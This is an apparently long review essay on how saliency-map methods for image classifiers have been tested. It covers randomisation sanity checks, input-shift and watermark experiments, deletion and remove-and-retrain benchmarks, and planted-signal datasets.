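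Using AlexNet, an image network from 2012, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the record of the forward pass fixed and started from the most active unit, another unit picked at random, and a random mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, particularly for the deeper layers. The record already contains much of the object's shape, so the object appears whichever class is chosen. They also ran the procedure on a network with random weights and found that the size of the highlighted area depends on the architecture and not on anything learned.

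Their paper also shows how attractive the pictures were. It praises the hybrid for its clarity and uses it to cut objects out of photographs, with results close to the best of the time. A map that marks the foreground regardless of the class is still a good tool for this task.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple random network guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image. Their network has one convolutional layer, whose $N$ filters each respond to small patches of the image, and above it a layer that adds up the responses. All the weights are random. Let $y$ be a patch, $w^{(i)}$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_i$ the weight from that filter's response to the class score. For this patch, guided backpropagation gives, up to scale,

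$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\; w^{(i)}\; \mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0\big]$$

Only filters that responded to the patch $y$ contribute, and a filter responds only if it points to the same side as the patch. When many such filters are added together, their components in other directions cancel out, leaving a sum that points along $y$. For example, if eight filters with the same positive weight are spaced evenly around a circle and the patch is $(1, 0)$, three filters respond: $(1, 0)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Their sum is $(2.41, 0)$, a brighter copy of the patch. Doing this for every patch reproduces the picture.

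For the plain gradient, $V_i$ replaces $\max(V_i, 0)$. Because $V_i$ is negative as often as positive, the terms cancel and leave noise. Plain deconvolution also gives noise in this network, but adding a pooling layer makes it behave like guided backpropagation. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters is enough to keep the recovery error below 0.1.

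Trained filters don't point evenly in all directions, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to a trained network. But Nie and colleagues also looked at a trained VGG network and a photograph of a tabby cat. The guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps were nearly the same for the top class as for classes picked at random, while the gradient changed greatly. (Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen little change in the gradient's pictures either. They used a different network, and it is hard to compare two noisy pictures by eye.)

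Guided backpropagation was not the only method with this weakness. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that seven methods with modified backward passes fail the weight test, including deconvolution and LRP. Such a method multiplies the signal by one matrix for each layer it passes. If the matrices contain no negative numbers, their product gets closer and closer to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = c\gamma^{T}$. For any starting signal $v$,

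$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{T} v)$$

and since $\gamma^{T} v$ is a single number, the result is always the same picture $c$, brighter or darker. Neither the class nor the weights near the output can then change what the map highlights. Of the modified methods in the analysis, only DeepLIFT escaped this. The basic LRP rule also passes negative relevance back, so the argument doesn't cover it.

### Shifting the input

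The input-shift test of November 2017 attacks a different weakness. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, ran it on a network that classifies MNIST digits. If $m$ is the constant that they add to each image and a first-layer unit originally computes $w^{T}x + b$, the unit's new offset is $b - w^{T}m$, so that

$$w^{T}(x + m) + (b - w^{T}m) = w^{T}x + b$$

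Everything above the first layer is identical, and so are all the predictions. They argue that the maps should be identical too.

With a shift of −1, which recodes black from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0, the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, but Kindermans and colleagues found a shift in a checkered pattern that made it fail too. They then used a hand-drawn cat to calculate a shift that would make gradient times input produce the cat. Several methods showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the data, was unaffected, but it later failed the weight test in *When Explanations Lie*.

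The picture of the cat is less damning than it seems. After the shift of −1, a baseline of zeros stands for a white image instead of a black one, so integrated gradients on the second network gives exactly what it would give on the first with a white baseline. Researchers already knew that a map depends on its baseline. Erasing the cat from a shifted image could also change the output, because the first layer would still subtract the cat. The test does show that a reader who doesn't know how the images were coded can't interpret the map, however clear it looks.

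### What people took from the pictures

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blame much of this on the appeal of pictures. An evocative picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful, and Leavitt and Morcos think this feeling helped methods spread before anyone had verified them. The problem is worse for gradient-based methods, which tend to emphasise edges. Human vision also picks out edges, so the maps will match what people expect to see even if they show nothing about the model. Researchers who rely on examples can also choose the ones that suit them, deliberately or not.

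If saliency maps gave people real understanding, people who see them should be better at predicting what a network will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies that tested this. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the maps did not help people predict the behaviour of a network that answers questions about images. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images. These results fit the diagnosis, but a faithful map could also fail to help because heatmaps convey a network's behaviour poorly. Neither study measured whether attractive maps made researchers less inclined to test them, which Leavitt and Morcos infer from the history.

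There is some evidence that empty explanations satisfy people, though it comes from text, not heatmaps. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had people solve chess puzzles with advice from a program. Some got a useful reason for each recommended move, and others got an uninformative remark like "This move is the most advantageous". Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality.

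### The watermark experiments

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested directly, in *Feature salience*, whether maps highlight what a network has learned or what stands out in the picture. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

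The networks trained on the first set used the clue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines. For each test image, with and without the watermark, they divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score over the whole image. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue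 or useless during training explained only 2 or 3%. The results were much like those for two comparison maps that ignore the network, an edge filter and the raw image, where the presence of the watermark explained 39% and 51% of the variation.

Someone who uses these maps to look for shortcuts would therefore see the watermark highlighted both for a network that relies on it and for one that has no reason to. The maps may still be faithful, though. A network from the second set might use the watermark's pixels to cancel it out and recognize the animal behind it, and a watermark might disrupt the output of a network trained without any. A faithful map could highlight the watermark in either case.

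A further experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to explain away. They reversed the colour coding, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the score of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for two of the three training sets. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark a high score, as an edge filter would. So some of the methods seem to follow raw brightness values and others edges, which is not what users want to know. Clark and colleagues left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation tests. They also ignored the signs of the scores, which carry much of the information integrated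 gradients gives about the weights.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A randomisation test is easy to pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, and printed the resulting noise as a map, would pass. The textbook also notes that SmoothGrad passes, although its map for a random network resembles a noisy edge detector rather than noise.

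Edges can in fact appear in a perfectly faithful map of a random network. Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\; w_{pq}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the unit at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform region all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some are on and others off, and the value changes. The edges in this map come from the architecture, which is part of the model. The workshop paper had already conjectured that architecture strongly shapes the lower layers and that these dominate the maps.

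Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, build on this. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. If a random network responds to the digit at all, its map will show the digit, and so will the map of a trained network. The two maps are similar, but the task is to blame and not the method. They propose to measure the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ across several tasks $t$:

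$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a random one. They then designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one task, each image combined a digit with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. One network had to name the digit, and another had to name the added shape. In another task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the relevant object, and both maps differed from those of random networks.

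Yona and Greenfeld's result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. It doesn't justify using the method on ordinary photographs, where its maps of trained and random networks still look the same. A single artificial task can make the sum over tasks large, but someone reading an X-ray has only one task. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye, although they knew what the maps should show. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods.

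Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures similarity. For two patches $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index multiplies a factor that compares their average scores by a factor that compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is this factor. A noisy method therefore gets the best possible score, whether or not the noise has anything to do with the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are notoriously noisy, which would help them pass.

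Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, even the class scores may stay similar when a layer is randomised. In a deletion test that covers regions with a blurred copy of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperform the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

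Binder helped invent LRP, just as Sundararajan and Taly helped invent integrated gradients, so some of the test's critics were defending their own methods. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the point about the lower layers doesn't apply when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even then. The deletion result is also ambiguous. Blurring an object usually lowers its class score, so a method that copies object outlines could do well for that reason alone.

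In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, a network with skip connections. So the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

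Hedström and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much the entropy $\xi$ of the map's scores, a measure of how widely they spread over different values, rises when the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map of the random network. Across ten methods and four combinations of network and data, no method was consistently the best. The randomisation tests are therefore good at exposing a map that doesn't change at all and poor at ranking maps that do.

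### How much of the delay this explains

The weight test needs only a trained network, a copy with random weights, and the existing code for drawing the maps. It doesn't need a known right answer, so neither effort nor the lack of ground truth can explain why it took until 2018. Mahendran and Vedaldi had even computed pictures from a random network in 2016. Most likely, the maps looked convincing enough that people didn't think to test them. Guided backpropagation fits this explanation best, because its clean pictures were the only evidence for it.

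Judging maps by eye also misdirected the search for better methods. The plain gradient depends on the weights but looks noisy, and researchers treated the noise as a defect. Guided backpropagation removed it by discarding negative signals, which made its maps insensitive to the class.

The habit of judging maps by their looks explains less well why the 2016 warning had so little effect. The SmoothGrad paper appeared eight months later and still relied on side-by-side pictures. The habit also doesn't explain why tests with planted signals took longer to arrive than other tests. By 2015 Samek and colleagues were already asking for an objective way to evaluate heatmaps instead of trusting their eyes, but they chose to test them by deleting pixels from ordinary photographs.

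## The claim that a trained network has no known right answer

Researchers who wanted something better than their own eyes faced an argument that seemed to rule it out:

1. A trained network is too complex for anyone to read off which features it relies on.
2. If someone did know which features it relies on, they would not need a saliency map.
3. So whenever a map would be useful, there is nothing to score it against.

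Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if they knew what mattered to a model, they "would not need to estimate feature importance in the first place". The argument was still current in 2025, when Cai, Ardoin and colleagues called it the "paradox of explanation evaluation" in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*.

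### What two papers of 2017 concluded from it

In the SmoothGrad paper, Smilkov and colleagues judge maps by eye because, they write, there is "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation". They look at visual coherence and at what they call discriminativity. If a picture contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for each label should fall on the matching object. To check this, they scaled the two maps to the same range, subtracted one from the other and looked at the result.

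*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends setting the method's main parameter, the noise level, to 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values because the maps then look sharp and keep the structure of the image. Yet the paper acknowledges that the speckle in a plain gradient map might faithfully describe what the network does. If it does, a noise level chosen to remove the speckle also removes some accurate information about the network.

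In their pictures, guided backpropagation seemed to discriminate least between the two objects, and they left the reason as an open question. The weaker discrimination was probably a symptom of the fault that the randomisation tests exposed a year later.

Sundararajan and colleagues draw a different conclusion in the integrated gradients paper, where they report that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving method. They rejected deletion tests because a score may fall only because the network was not trained on pictures with missing pixels. They also rejected localisation tests, which compare the highlighted pixels with an object's outline, because the network may use the surroundings too. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients highlighted part of the leaf underneath, and a localisation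 test would count that as an error even if the network does use the leaf.

They therefore turned to axioms. In addition to the rule about single features that guided backpropagation breaks, they require implementation invariance, which says that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same maps. LRP and DeepLIFT violate it. Adding two more axioms and completeness leaves only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

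Axioms can rule out a method, but they can't show that a particular map is right. They also leave open the choice of baseline and how to split credit in cases like $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Although Sundararajan and colleagues had given up on testing, they use small known-answer tests to show that other methods break the axioms. These tests use functions that anyone can read, such as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$.

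### Deleting pixels from the original network

A deletion test doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the network relies on. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly. Samek and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by the map's scores.
2. Fill the top-ranked square with random values and record the network's score for the class it first predicted.
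3. Do the same with the next square, and so on for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.
4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps and over 5,040 images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big) \Big\rangle$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares, $L$ is the number of steps and the angle brackets mean the average over images. Suppose a score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5 and then to 0.3. The AOPC is $(0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.33$. If another map picks the same two squares in the opposite order and the score goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.3, the AOPC is only 0.23.

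Samek and colleagues also ran the test with the squares in random order. Deconvolution came second to LRP. The same network's gradient maps did worse than the random order on SUN397, a collection of scenes, but at first did clearly better than it on another collection, MIT Places. The network was trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are unreliable on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

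After a few steps of a deletion test, every picture is unlike the training pictures. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this can matter using ResNet-50, a standard network that gets 76.68% of ImageNet's test images right. When they replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way got 63.53% right. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

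The comparison with a random order removes only part of this problem. Both orders alter the same number of pixels, but some patterns of damage disrupt a network's predictions more than others. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that the maps of real methods are often hard to distinguish from randomly generated ones using existing tests of this kind.

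A second criterion used by Samek and colleagues shows how hard it was to stop judging heatmaps by their appearance. They compressed the heatmaps and compared file sizes, assuming that a good map is sparse and free of noise. LRP did best here too, averaging about 154 kilobytes against 177 to 183 for the gradient, but a completely blank map would have scored far better than either.

### Removing and retraining

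Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) applies the same idea to whole data sets. Hooker and colleagues computed a map for every training and test image, ranked the pixels, and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, measured its accuracy on the altered test set, and repeated the training five times. A better map should make accuracy fall further. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

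The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower numbers are better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
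| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Three of the most popular methods did worse than picking pixels at random, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse still on two of the datasets. After the 90% of pixels it picked were removed, networks still correctly classified 83.14% of Food 101 images, almost as many as with the full images.

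The two winners are close relatives of SmoothGrad. Both start from maps $g$ of several noisy copies of the image. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Since

$$\text{mean}(g^2) = \text{var}(g) + \text{mean}(g)^2$$

the two nearly agree whenever the average gradient is small compared with its fluctuations, which Hooker and colleagues found to be true of many images. They could not explain why these methods did so well, but they noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture.

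Before the large experiments, they checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label depends only on $z$. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain $z$, while the noise $\eta$ enters all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares, then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones. They took this as proof that retraining is necessary.

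The algebra supports a different reading. The least-squares weight of feature $i$ is proportional to

$$a_i - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}\; d_i$$

For the 12 uninformative features, $a_i$ is zero, but the second term generally isn't. The model uses these features to subtract the noise $\eta$ from the other four. Deleting them brings the noise back, and the model fails. So the deletion test correctly showed that the fitted model relied on all 16 features, while ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the label.

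### Two copies of the same feature

Duplicate features show the difference most clearly. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Of the three features, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $y$, and $x_3$ is a coin toss. The model is $f = x_1$, so the correct map is $(1, 0, 0)$.

Replacing $x_1$ with its mean, zero, makes the original model output zero for every input. Its accuracy falls to chance, so an ordinary deletion test confirms the map. In ROAR, however, the retrained model uses $x_2$ instead and still classifies every input correctly. Removing any other single feature also leaves accuracy at 100%, so the correct map looks no better than a random one.

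After two removals, ROAR prefers a wrong map. The correct map gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ the same score, so the second feature to go is $x_2$ half the time, and average accuracy is 75%. A map of $(1, 1, 0)$, which credits a feature the model ignores, removes both copies and brings accuracy down to 50%. (Random removal gives 83%.)

Hooker and colleagues tried to account for redundancy by removing features at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy goes. But a correct map gives an unused copy a score of zero, so that copy may remain until nearly the end. They also concede that a random ranking can beat the best possible one when a model ignores some of its inputs, though they consider deep networks exempt because every feature can contribute to the output. However, Cai and colleagues point out that training doesn't guarantee that a model uses every relevant feature.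 Photographs are also highly redundant, since a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, fix this by recomputing the map after each round of removal and retraining. In the example, the second model relies on $x_2$, so a faithful method now marks $x_2$, and removing it lowers accuracy to 50%. On the data with 16 features, a linear model's weights did worse than the true ranking under ordinary ROAR but exactly as well under this recursive version.

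They then tested four ways of scoring words on eight text data sets. They summarized each method's performance as the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random removal, as a percentage of the largest possible area, so zero means no better than random. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with one type of network and 56.7% with another. No method was best in every case. If this holds for images too, a ranking of methods on one network does little to predict their ranking on another.

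### Which network does the test examine?

ROAR measures the accuracy of networks trained after the saliency maps were made. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) objects to this, and the survey *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that tests with retraining do not directly assess the original explanation of a particular input. The recursive version moves further from the original network because, after the first round, it also explains the retrained networks. Madsen and colleagues accept that this version evaluates a type of network rather than a specific one.

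Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that if accuracy falls after the top-ranked pixels are removed, those pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible when the comparison is with removing scattered pixels at random, but it fails when the shape of the removed area matters. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows this failure with photographs of birds. It compares two ways of removing pixels that don't depend on the network, one taking pixels scattered at random and the other a single random rectangle.

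| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A rectangle placed blindly would therefore look like an excellent explanation. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad also removed connected areas, which casts doubt on their success. They may have succeeded partly by finding what the network used and partly by leaving fewer neighbouring pixels from which to guess the missing ones.

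### Reading the label from the gaps

Retraining can also make a good map look bad. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The new network can no longer use the object itself, but it can get every answer right from the position of the painted area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and show that the problem occurs with real pictures. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only the shapes of the removed areas and no pixel values. For one method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

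Text has the same problem. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that marks the word "bad" as evidence that a review is negative. Masking the word in negative reviews leaves it only in positive ones, so its presence now indicates that a review is positive.

A sign of this appears in the results of Hooker and colleagues, who also ran the test in reverse, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. On Birdsnap, networks reached 62.64% accuracy when trained on the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, 60.30% on the 10% it ranked lowest, and only about 38% on a random 10%. It is hard to see how the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels could both be so much more useful than random ones unless the pattern of the gaps helped.

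Cai and colleagues offer another explanation, which may also be true. A large negative score is strong evidence against the class, so the pixel affects the network's output. ROAR ranks such pixels last and leaves them in the picture, where a new network can learn from them. In an example with integrated gradients, ranking pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, brought accuracy 6% below that of random removal. Hooker and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of the same kind when they squared the scores, which also drops the sign, and their three basic methods did slightly better than chance.

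Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked features and retrain only the last layer, which preserves most of the original network. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. But keeping pixels instead of removing them can change how methods rank. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels on ImageNet, guided backpropagation reached 71.03% accuracy, well above the 63.60% for random pixels. Squared SmoothGrad, one of the best methods in ROAR, which removes pixels, got 63.25%.

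Rong and colleagues' own repair, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the gaps hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. The pictures then look natural enough that retraining makes little difference. The rankings of eight methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 with this fill, compared with only 0.15 with a constant fill. ROAD therefore leaves out retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

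Changing the fill also reversed some rankings. Among four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the one with ordinary SmoothGrad moved from last under ROAR to first with the new fill, while the squared and variance versions dropped to the last two places. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so this doesn't overturn the ImageNet results, but it shows how much a method's ranking can depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

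Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, avoid the leak differently, by training a single extra network on randomly masked inputs and using it to score every method. Since these masks don't depend on any map, the network can't learn to read labels from the masks' shapes. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a similar scheme, which fine-tunes with random masks and then makes the test masks resemble them.

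### Blurred maps score better

None of this has produced a test that people can use without caution. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before running ROAR and ROAD on them. A blur uses neither the network nor the picture, so it can't add information about the network to the map. Yet the blurred map scored better than the original in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The comparisons covered nine kinds of map (including random and edge-filter ones), three image datasets and three removal rates. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved the score almost as often, in 74 comparisons under ROAR and 76 under ROAD.

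They correctly conclude that a better score is not in itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model, but this doesn't mean the blurred maps were worse. Multiplying a map by −1 ruins its ranking of regions without losing information, and reversing the sign again restores the ranking without adding information. Blurring might likewise improve the ranking by averaging out errors. The random rectangle is stronger evidence for their conclusion because it contains no information about the network.

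Researchers still use both tests. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible criteria, though it takes a lot of computation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to tables of census and credit data, and *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD to score a new method for images because retraining takes too much computation. The census table has 104 columns, many of which are yes/no columns for the categories of a single variable. Any one of these can be worked out from the others in its group, so the table also has the duplicate problem.

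### A right answer for the method

The argument's first premise is true of an arbitrary trained network only in a limited sense. Nobody can directly see what such a network relies on, but researchers can change an input and record exactly how the output responds. If the score of a wolf picture falls when someone covers the snow, that drop is a fact about the network. There is no agreement about which changes a saliency map should predict, and this causes much of the trouble with deletion tests.

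The larger mistake is to conclude that saliency methods can't be tested because a particular map of a particular network perhaps can't be scored. A method can be run on any network, including one whose answer is known, for instance because someone planted a signal that the network had to use. Laboratories likewise check a balance with known weights before weighing an unknown sample. As with the two-unit network, a failure would be more informative than a pass. The randomisation tests don't even need a known answer.

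By 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues had scored gradient methods on DNA with inserted motifs in their DeepLIFT work, which both the SmoothGrad paper and the integrated gradients paper cite. The argument that a trained network has no known right answer therefore can't have stopped everyone, and it doesn't explain why even deletion tests didn't appear until 2015. It probably influenced where the effort went afterwards. For ROAR, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. They also had a data set with 16 features, four of which they knew carried the signal, but they used it only to compare three ready-made rankings and never ran a saliency method on it.

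## Building models whose right answer is known

Anyone who makes a data set can decide where its signal lies, as Hooker and colleagues did with their 16 features. But such data can test saliency methods only if the network uses that signal and nothing else. Most problems with planted-signal benchmarks come from this requirement.

### Planting a signal

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the cleanest recipe. One version goes like this:

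1. Take photographs of two similar species of bird and replace every label with the result of a coin toss.
2. Add a watermark to each photograph that came up heads.
3. Train a network to predict heads or tails, and measure its accuracy on new photographs treated in the same way.
4. Compute saliency maps and see how much of each map lies where the watermark can appear.

After the coin tosses, nothing in the original photographs predicts the label, so a network that ignores the watermark will be right half the time on average. In a milder version, each label keeps its value with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, so expected accuracy without the watermark can't exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$. With 200 test photographs and coin-toss labels, the chance of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly is about $10^{-44}$, so a network with that accuracy must be using the watermark.

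The score is the share of the map that falls in the altered region $F$:

$$A(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$. The region has to include every pixel that the watermark could have touched, even in photographs without one. A network may learn that an empty corner means tails, and a faithful map of a tails photograph would then highlight the empty corner.

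Accuracy is indirect evidence, and an intervention can confirm it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, add the signal to images that don't have it and count how often the prediction moves to the class $j$ that the signal accompanied in training:

$$SC_j = P\big(\text{class of } x^{+} = j \;\big|\; \text{class of } x \neq j\big)$$

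Here $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ with the signal added. In one of their data sets, a hospital tag appears on the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. A score of 0.9 would mean that pasting the tag onto other X-rays changed the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90% of them. They count a network as relying on a signal if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and class.

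### Objects pasted into scenes

The July 2019 benchmark in Yang and Kim (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, is less strict. It requires knowing only that a feature matters more to one network than to another, not exactly how important it is. Yang and Kim cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pair, or 100,000 in total. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene.

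They then removed the object or the scene. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 10.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object in scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

A saliency map of the object network should therefore score the dog higher than a map of the scene network for the same picture. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

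In a finer version, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks on pictures with dogs. For the first network, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so the dog identified the scene. For each later network, dogs appeared in one more kind of scene, until they appeared in all ten and gave no information about the scene. Grad-CAM tracked this change well, while guided backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges almost regardless of how informative the dog was. Yang and Kim scored each method by how closely its maps tracked the loss of accuracy on bamboo forests when the dog was missing. But this loss was between 14 and 21 percentage points for the first six networks and at most 2 points for the other four, so a method could score well by distinguishing these two groups without detecting any finer differences.

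Another of their tests adds a dog-like pattern to a picture, adjusted by computer so that the network's output hardly changes. They count a saliency map as misleading if that area's average score changes by more than 10%. All the saliency methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the pattern much higher scores in over 80% of the pictures.

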